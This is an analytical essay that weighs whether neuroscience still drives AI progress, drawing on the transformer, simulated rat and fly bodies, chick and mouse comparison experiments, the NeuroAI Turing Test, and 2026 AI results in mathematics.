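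Data can still be useful even if a theory has to come first. Ganguli bases his case for complex synapses on a mathematical theory of memory, as Gershman would require, but that theory starts from a limit that real synapses have.

Gershman suggests looking to neuroscience for agreement instead of inspiration. If engineers invent an algorithm and neuroscientists then find evidence of it in the brain, the engineers are probably on a good track, at least if they want human-like intelligence. Neuroscience would be one more benchmark, most useful when the ordinary ones can't distinguish between candidate algorithms. He regards agreement as neither necessary nor sufficient for a good algorithm. That caution is justified, because an engineer who chose a language model in 2017 by how closely its mechanisms resembled the brain's would probably have rejected the transformer.

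### The transformer

Buonomano's case centres on the transformer, the design behind large language models. In the early 2010s, recurrent networks seemed the natural choice for speech and language, partly because brains appear to handle time in a similar way. A recurrent network reads one word at a time and carries an internal state from each step to the next. During training, the error travels back through these steps and tends to fade or explode. If each step shrinks it by 10 per cent, about 0.003 per cent remains after 100 steps.

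The transformer, introduced in 2017, avoids this by taking in a whole passage at once, with each word tagged with its position. It calculates how strongly each word relates to every other and mixes their information accordingly. Buonomano points out that it has no recurrent connections, no internal dynamics and no way to tell time. ChatGPT can't wait ten seconds before naming the capital of Canada unless it runs a separate program. ChatGPT's only working memory is the text itself, which gets longer with every word it adds. Engineers call the word-by-word comparison "attention", but it has little to do with what most cognitive neuroscientists mean by that. The comparison also requires multiplying one set of activities by another, which would be awkward to do with neurons.

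Advocates of NeuroAI have not settled on a reply. In the white paper, Zador and colleagues called attention-based networks "loosely inspired" by the brain. In 2024 Zador told Middlebrooks that transformers were "almost a counterexample to the successes of NeuroAI" and attributed their success to how well they suit current chips. Two years later, Zador and colleagues again listed the transformer's attention among the ideas that AI got from neuroscience. Zador's 2024 answer is the most convincing. Huckins, in *The co-evolution of neuroscience and AI*, does trace transformers back to research on attention in psychology, but that is a much looser connection than one to a specific finding about neurons.

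The transformer shows that AI can make a major advance by moving away from the brain. One such advance doesn't prove that the next will come the same way, and Buonomano doesn't say it must. In *Dean Buonomano explores the concept of time in neuroscience and physics* (Middlebrooks, 2025), he says that AI rests on basic principles of neuroscience and that there may be "some truth" in the idea that it will need more of them. But he expects the two fields to keep diverging, mainly because digital computers easily perform operations that neural circuits can't. He notes that even the newer recurrent designs often have no clear parallel in the brain.

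Huckins describes a similar disagreement at a Stanford symposium in October 2024. Dan Yamins, who works on both brains and AI, argued that artificial systems need not follow the latest neuroscience to work well. The computer scientist James Landay replied that the brain runs on 20 watts, and Huckins also reports Ganguli's hope that psychology and neuroscience could reduce AI's need for data. Brains do use little energy and data, but it doesn't follow that AI needs neuroscience to do the same.

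Zador also had to give up a prediction about language models. Until the week he first tried ChatGPT, he had been telling researchers at DeepMind and Google that a language model would never be any good without experience of the physical world. He then took comfort when an early version failed to explain the trouble with making shoelaces from uncooked spaghetti, but GPT-4 explained it at length. Zador now says that language is only a tiny part of what people do. This position is reasonable but narrower, because it shifts the case for neuroscience from intelligence in general towards bodies and behaviour.

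### A shrinking contribution

People who discussed the preprint online in 2022 also objected that researchers had been saying for years that AI needed something new, and had often suggested neuroscience. Meanwhile, they argued, scaling kept working better than sceptics expected, and ideas from neuroscience accounted for less and less of the progress. In their view, the paper's 27 signatures showed what the signatories believed but didn't reverse that trend. Others replied that some signatories held senior posts at leading AI companies and could take the field in the direction they wanted.

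That had not happened by late 2024. Zador guessed that fewer than 1 per cent of the people at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, were interested in what neuroscience might do for AI. DeepMind's founders had regarded building intelligence and understanding the brain as one project. Middlebrooks suggested that the company had failed in that mission, but Zador wondered whether it had abandoned it instead, and he blamed a "gold rush" for language models.

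Zador and colleagues agree that the exchange between the fields has declined, but they disagree about the cause and call the decline a missed opportunity. Companies with billions at stake would presumably keep using neuroscience if it gave them an advantage, but they might also neglect ideas that take ten years to produce results. The decline is mild evidence that neuroscience has less to offer, and stronger evidence that AI can make rapid progress without it.

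### Birds and aeroplanes

Critics often say that engineers don't study birds to build better planes. Zador and colleagues answer, first, that the pioneers of aviation did study birds and that some engineers still do. Pfau made the same point about the Wright brothers on Twitter, and their letters support it. According to the text in *Information, Please*, Wilbur Wright wrote to the Smithsonian Institution in 1899 that watching birds left no doubt that extraordinary feats of flight were possible. A year later, in *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, he wrote that he believed buzzards recover their balance after a gust by twisting one wing tip up and the other down. This specific mechanism is a better example of learning from nature than most of those in the white paper. But it comes from the beginning of aviation, so someone who thinks AI no longer needs neuroscience can accept it.

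They also argue that many AI researchers are trying to match people, whereas aircraft designers aren't trying to match birds. If engineers wanted a machine that could fly through dense foliage and settle gently on a branch, they would do well to watch how birds do it.

This is persuasive for the forest. For AI in general, it depends on an ambiguity in the term "human-level", which describes what a machine can do, not how it does it. A machine that translates a novel well has reached a human standard whatever happens inside it, and Zador and colleagues themselves now count solving open problems in mathematics among the achievements of current AI. The answer is strongest where how a machine does something matters as well as the result, as in the embodied Turing test.

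Zador thinks how a machine does a task matters more widely than that. A self-driving car might have fewer accidents than a human driver, he told Middlebrooks, but people would still reject it if it occasionally hit a child anyone should have seen. He wants machines to make the mistakes people make, and he believes this requires them to work as much like people as possible. That aim is reasonable, but engineers can also look for inhuman mistakes and train against them directly, and Zador gives no evidence that imitating the brain would remove them more reliably.

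The Algorithmic Bridge answers the analogy in another way, arguing that engineers could depart from birds because they had aerodynamics, whereas AI left the brain behind too early, without a comparable science of intelligence. Ganguli hopes for such a science too. The transformer is a problem for this argument, though, because its designers departed from the brain without waiting for a science of intelligence.

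### The remaining bet

Zador sees no reason for engineers who build commercial language models to learn neuroscience. But he bets that current methods may level off before they reach human ability without some really new ideas.

Zador's most striking evidence comes from dogs. A Great Dane weighs about a hundred times as much as a Chihuahua, yet they have nearly the same genetic instructions for building a brain, and both learn to walk. In his group's simulations, a network trained to control one body failed when the body changed by 10 or 20 per cent. Zador suspects that animals can control such different bodies because they develop in stages, each of which solves part of the problem. His idea is worth investigating, but an engineer might get the same flexibility by training a network on thousands of different bodies.

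Zador can also cite a recent idea that he borrowed from biology himself. Because a genome can't list every connection in a brain, he and his colleague Alexei Koulakov trained a small network to predict the weights of a larger one. They compressed the larger network by factors of 100 to 1,000 with little loss of performance on standard image tests, and the compressed versions were better at learning new tasks. The idea came from the size of the genome, however, and not from any recording of a brain.

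In 2026 Zador and colleagues presented NeuroAI research as preparation for when current methods stall, "whether the current paradigm plateaus in three years or in fifteen". A forecast with such a distant deadline is hard to disprove. They make a more testable claim when they name three gaps that scaling alone is unlikely to close: AI's clumsiness in the physical world, its failure to keep learning as animals do, and its heavy use of energy and data.

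## What the evidence since 2022 shows

Since the October 2022 preprint, several research groups have trained artificial animals to copy living ones, or given artificial and living animals the same task. Their results help show whether machines can match animals and how much neuroscience contributes when they do.

### A simulated rat and a simulated fly

The work closest to the white paper's plan came from the Harvard laboratory of Bence Ölveczky, who had helped edit the white paper. For *A virtual rodent predicts the structure of neural activity across behaviours* (2024), Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues filmed rats with six cameras while recording from their brains, for a total of 607 hours. Software tracked 23 points on each rat and fitted a simulated skeleton to them. The team then used reinforcement learning to train a network on 847 five-second clips, rewarding it more the closer its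 simulated body stayed to the real rat. Fifty times a second, the network received the state of that body and the real rat's movements over the next 20 to 200 milliseconds, then set the forces at 38 joints.

The network could also copy movements that were not in its training clips, but small errors built up, and the researchers reset the body whenever it strayed too far. It might pass for a rat in a short clip, but it could not look for food on its own, because it always received the real rat's next move in advance and never had to decide what to do.

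It was more successful as a model of the brain. Aldarondo and colleagues compared its activity with that of neurons in the motor cortex and the sensorimotor striatum, a deeper region that also helps control movement. The network's activity predicted the neurons' activity better than any measured feature of the rats' movements did. This suggests that both regions help compute the forces needed for a desired movement. When the team made the simulated body heavier or lighter than a real rat's, the network often imitated the rats' movements less well, and many versions also predicted the neurons' activity less well.

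Neuroscience gained the most from the project. The body, movements and brain recordings came from biology, but the training method came from machine learning, where researchers had already used similar methods on simulated humanoids and animated characters.

The network's internal signals contained random noise, and during training it learned to keep the noise low where precision mattered. When the researchers spread the noise evenly, the virtual rat imitated less well and failed more often. Neuroscientists had proposed a similar principle in 2002, but the network learned it through training, so engineers would not have needed to take it from neuroscience.

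Later work has had similar aims. The review *Embodied sensorimotor control* (2025) describes a simulated mouse with muscled forelimbs, which researchers used to interpret how the mouse cortex registers errors in movement.

In *Whole-body physics simulation of fruit fly locomotion*, Vaxenburg, Siwanowicz and colleagues (2025) took a female fruit fly apart, imaged the pieces under a microscope and rebuilt it as 67 simulated parts. They trained one network to fly, using 216 recorded flights lasting about 43 seconds in total, and another to walk, using about 64 minutes of video. On 56 new flights, the simulated fly's median position error was 0.25 millimetres, about a twelfth of its body length.

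Knowledge of real flies did make training much faster here. Flies steer mainly by making small changes to a regular wing beat, so Vaxenburg and colleagues supplied a fixed beat and trained the network to adjust it. However, that knowledge came from filming wings. The team used a general-purpose learning algorithm and left the wiring diagram of the fly's nervous system for future work.

A careful judge could tell the simulated fly from a real one. Real flies changed their wing-beat frequency by up to 40 beats a second during manoeuvres, while the simulated fly changed its frequency by about 10 at most. The team treated this comparison cautiously because the recorded flights came from a larger species than the one they had modelled. The project also gave engineers new ways to simulate air forces and sticky feet, which are now part of the open-source physics simulator MuJoCo and can be used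 with other bodies.

### Raising chicks and machines in the same room

Neither simulation shows whether a machine can learn what an animal learns from the same experience. Newborn chicks are good subjects for testing this because they can walk on their first day and researchers can control everything they see. They also imprint, becoming attached to the first object they see and staying close to it.

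*A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (Pak, Lee and colleagues, 2023) used data from chicks that had hatched in darkness and lived alone in a chamber between two screens. For the first week, each chick saw one object rocking through 60 degrees. In the second week, it had to choose between that object, often shown from a new angle, and an unfamiliar one. The researchers built a virtual copy of the chamber and raised 312 artificial agents in it. Each agent had a small convolutional network for vision and learned by reinforcement, with a reward for seeing something new.

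All the chicks imprinted, but only 37 per cent of the agents did. On the harder test, 87 per cent of the chicks recognised their object from new angles, compared with 5 per cent of the agents. Another 21 per cent of the agents tended to choose the wrong object, which often looked more like the original view. The agents were rewarded for novelty, which is an odd way to imitate imprinting because an imprinted chick stays with what it already knows.

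Garimella, Pak and colleagues (2024), in *A Newborn Embodied Turing Test for Comparing Object Segmentation*, used a more suitable reward, which grew as the object filled more of the agent's view. With this reward, all the agents, even the simplest, learned to approach the object. The object always appeared against the same background during training, so a learner that relied only on what appeared together would treat the two as one thing. When the background changed, all the chicks still recognised their object, but none of the agents did, although the team tried a variety of networks.

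This is good evidence for the white paper's claim that animals learn things that standard methods miss. But the experiments compared only behaviour, so an engineer cannot tell from them how the chick learns these things.

A third study found a smaller gap between chicks and networks. In *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (2024), Pandey, Lee and colleagues recorded 10,000 images from the viewpoint of an agent moving through each virtual chamber and trained networks on them without labels. Both convolutional networks and transformers learned to recognise the object from new angles. Networks that used the timing of the images to learn also did well and badly on the same views as the chicks.

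These networks had an easier task than the chicks, because they did not have to move and Pandey and colleagues trained a separate classifier on some of the test images to read out the networks' answers. Even so, the images contained enough information to learn from, so the failures in 2023 probably had more to do with the agents' rewards or how they learned to act. The result also weakens the claim that networks need far more visual experience than a newborn animal. The study did not test new backgrounds, so it does not explain the failure with them.

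### Mouse vs. AI

In 2025 the AI conference NeurIPS hosted a competition based on a task that mice had already learned. The mice ran on a floating ball, with their heads held still, and had five seconds to reach a grey object in a virtual landscape of trees and shrubs (Schneider, Canzano and colleagues, *Mouse vs. AI*, 2025). After about 13 sessions, they routinely succeeded more than 70 per cent of the time. Artificial agents received the same scenes as small grey images and controlled their forward, sideways and turning speeds.

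Competitors could train their agents in normal conditions and in fog. The organisers then added three visual disturbances that were not in the training. Each agent's score was the average of its mean success rate across conditions and its success rate in the worst one. In the organisers' first trials, mice coped well with the disturbances, but basic agents often failed.

The competitors improved on the basic agents. Pham, Dao and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating Simply, Aligning Deeply*, describe the winning entry and several of their own attempts that did worse:

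| Network | Average success (%) | Worst condition (%) | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers, with gating and rescaled images | 96.8 | 94.0 | 95.4 |
| Two layers, with gating only | 95.6 | 88.0 | 91.8 |
| Four layers | 91.4 | 84.0 | 87.7 |
| Four layers, trained on altered images | 72.6 | 47.0 | 59.8 |
| Twenty-four layers | 81.0 | 51.0 | 66.0 |

The gating let the network give some visual features more weight than others. Rescaling adjusted each image for the average brightness and contrast of earlier ones and accounted for most of the winner's lead over the plain two-layer version. Both are ordinary engineering techniques. A much larger network performed worse, so this is a small case in which the improvement came from neither scaling nor neuroscience.

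The winner's worst result is well above the 70 per cent threshold for an expert mouse, but that does not make the agent a better forager. A mouse may miss because it is no longer thirsty, and it has to control its legs on a moving ball, while the agent only sets three speeds. Still, the organisers had expected machines to learn visual robustness from animals, and a simple network did very well at it within months.

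Agents can still behave very differently from mice. *Of Mice and Machines* (2025) compares the two in a maze with a predator. The agents readily risked "death" to save a little effort, whereas the mice were more careful. But an agent's caution is determined by its reward, so a designer who wants more caution can increase the penalty for being caught.

### Comparing brains as well as behaviour

The competition's second track scored how well an agent's internal activity predicted recordings from the mouse's visual cortex. This is close to Feather and colleagues' NeuroAI Turing Test, which requires a model's internal activity and behaviour to differ from the animals' no more than the animals differ from one another.

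With only three mice, the statistical test can't reject even the worst model at the usual threshold of 0.05. Three mice give three distances between animals, and comparing a model with each mouse gives three more. Suppose the model does as badly as possible, with all its distances larger than those between mice. There are 20 ways to divide six ranked numbers into two groups of three, so a one-sided rank test gives p = 1/20 = 0.05. Feather and colleagues treat a model as different only if p is below the chosen threshold, so this model would pass. The verdict would then depend entirely on their other condition, that the model's distances must not be "systematically larger", and on how that phrase is defined.

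Comparing animals with each other can still be informative when the data are good. Feather and colleagues found that a fairly standard network already came close to passing on a well-known set of recordings of object recognition in primates. They conclude that the field needs harder benchmarks.

Instead of this margin, the mouse competition's second score used the average correlation between predicted and recorded activity, taken from the network's best layer. Pham and colleagues won this track too, with a 16-layer network that scored 0.152, against 0.145 for a two-layer one. They conclude that matching the brain takes a larger network, but the evidence is weak. The 16-layer network's own score ranged from 0.147 to 0.152 depending on how long they trained it. A correlation of 0.15 also accounts for only about 2 per cent of the variation in a neuron's activity, and without a comparison between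 mice we can't tell how much more a perfect model would explain.

Most versions of the larger network scored 89 to 91 per cent on robustness, below the simpler winner. In the virtual rat, by contrast, the networks that imitated best also had the most brain-like activity. These findings are compatible because the rat networks were rewarded for moving like a rat, while the foraging agents were rewarded for reaching a target. A network may therefore become more brain-like by learning to copy an animal, but not necessarily by learning to do a task well.

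An engineer therefore has little reason to adopt the NeuroAI Turing Test. Feather and colleagues accept that people can easily tell a model with superhuman abilities from a person, so such a model would not count as brain-like. That is sensible in a test for models of the brain, but it means a machine would fail for outperforming people. The test would matter more to engineers if brain-like activity made machines more robust, as Ganguli hopes. The competition could not show whether it does, because the rules forbade training agents on the brain recordings.

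### Mathematics without a body

The NeuroAI white paper suggested that matching animals' abilities could be most of the work towards general AI, and that abstract reasoning would be a smaller step afterwards. In 2026, AI made rapid progress in mathematics, one of the most abstract kinds of reasoning, without first acquiring an animal's physical skills.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reports that Alpöge found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks (*Lean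 verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

Levent Alpöge guided Claude's approach to the Riemann Hypothesis until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). An unreleased OpenAI model worked with less help. Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) reports that the company gave it about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by the model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reports in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (October 2026).

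These results show that a machine can reason at a high level without first matching a mouse's physical skills. They also fit Erdil's prediction that AI would master abstract mathematics before it could do a plumber's job. A defender of the white paper could correctly reply that general AI includes physical work, so mathematics is only part of the goal. On that view, though, animal-level skill is also only part of the goal, not the foundation for the rest.

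A subtler defence is that language models learn from text by people who have bodies, and may pick up some of what those people learned by seeing and moving. If so, sensorimotor experience still matters to machine reasoning, but machines can get it second-hand.

The results are less decisive about scaling alone, because developers have changed their methods as well as the size of their models. In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, Jean-Marc Fellous and colleagues attribute recent gains in reasoning partly to training on computer code and to reinforcement learning from people's judgements. Reinforcement learning draws partly on the study of animals, but that influence is old and does not show that AI needed new findings about the brain.

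The white paper's doubts about machines in the physical world have held up better. In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, published in January 2026, Fellous and colleagues still described how to make robots learn efficiently and how to guarantee their safety as open questions. None of the artificial animals in the experiments above had to pick up objects. But hard problems in robotics don't necessarily require neuroscience, and the simulated rat and fly learned to move with standard reinforcement learning.

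### What advocates asked for in 2026

*NeuroAI and Beyond* grew out of a workshop in August 2025 and includes a personal statement by Zador. In the main text, Fellous and colleagues propose that embodiment is "necessary (but not necessarily sufficient)" for general intelligence, partly because every agent that people agree is intelligent has a body. This is weak evidence, since every chess player also had a body before computers played chess. They also suggest that language models may already show "simulated" general intelligence and that a body may be key to the "actual" kind. Turing designed his test to avoid this kind of distinction. The claim is hard to check unless advocates can name a task that separates the two kinds.

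Fellous and colleagues' engineering proposals are easier to test. They want robots to have layers of control, as animals do, with fast reflexes at the bottom and slow planning at the top. The simulated fly already works a little like this. Vaxenburg and colleagues kept its trained flight controller fixed and added a second network, which used vision to steer the fly successfully over bumps and through a winding trench. They did not report whether a single network would have done worse. Fellous and colleagues also want two things that AI still needs despite its success in mathematics: the ability to keep learning without losing old memories, and chips that use far less power.

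The white paper's three requests have had mixed results. One was for researchers trained in both fields, and Fellous and colleagues are still calling for new training programmes, with exchanges of at least two or three months between laboratories. Another was for a shared platform, which exists only in parts. Researchers can freely use the fly model, the chick test and the mouse competition's software, but these are separate projects, and advocates still cite the particle physics laboratory CERN and the Webb telescope as models for something larger.

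Basic research has produced a lot of data, including wiring diagrams and recordings from many brain areas at once. Fellous and colleagues say they first need a theoretical framework to make sense of it. Gershman makes much the same objection to looking for algorithms in brain data.
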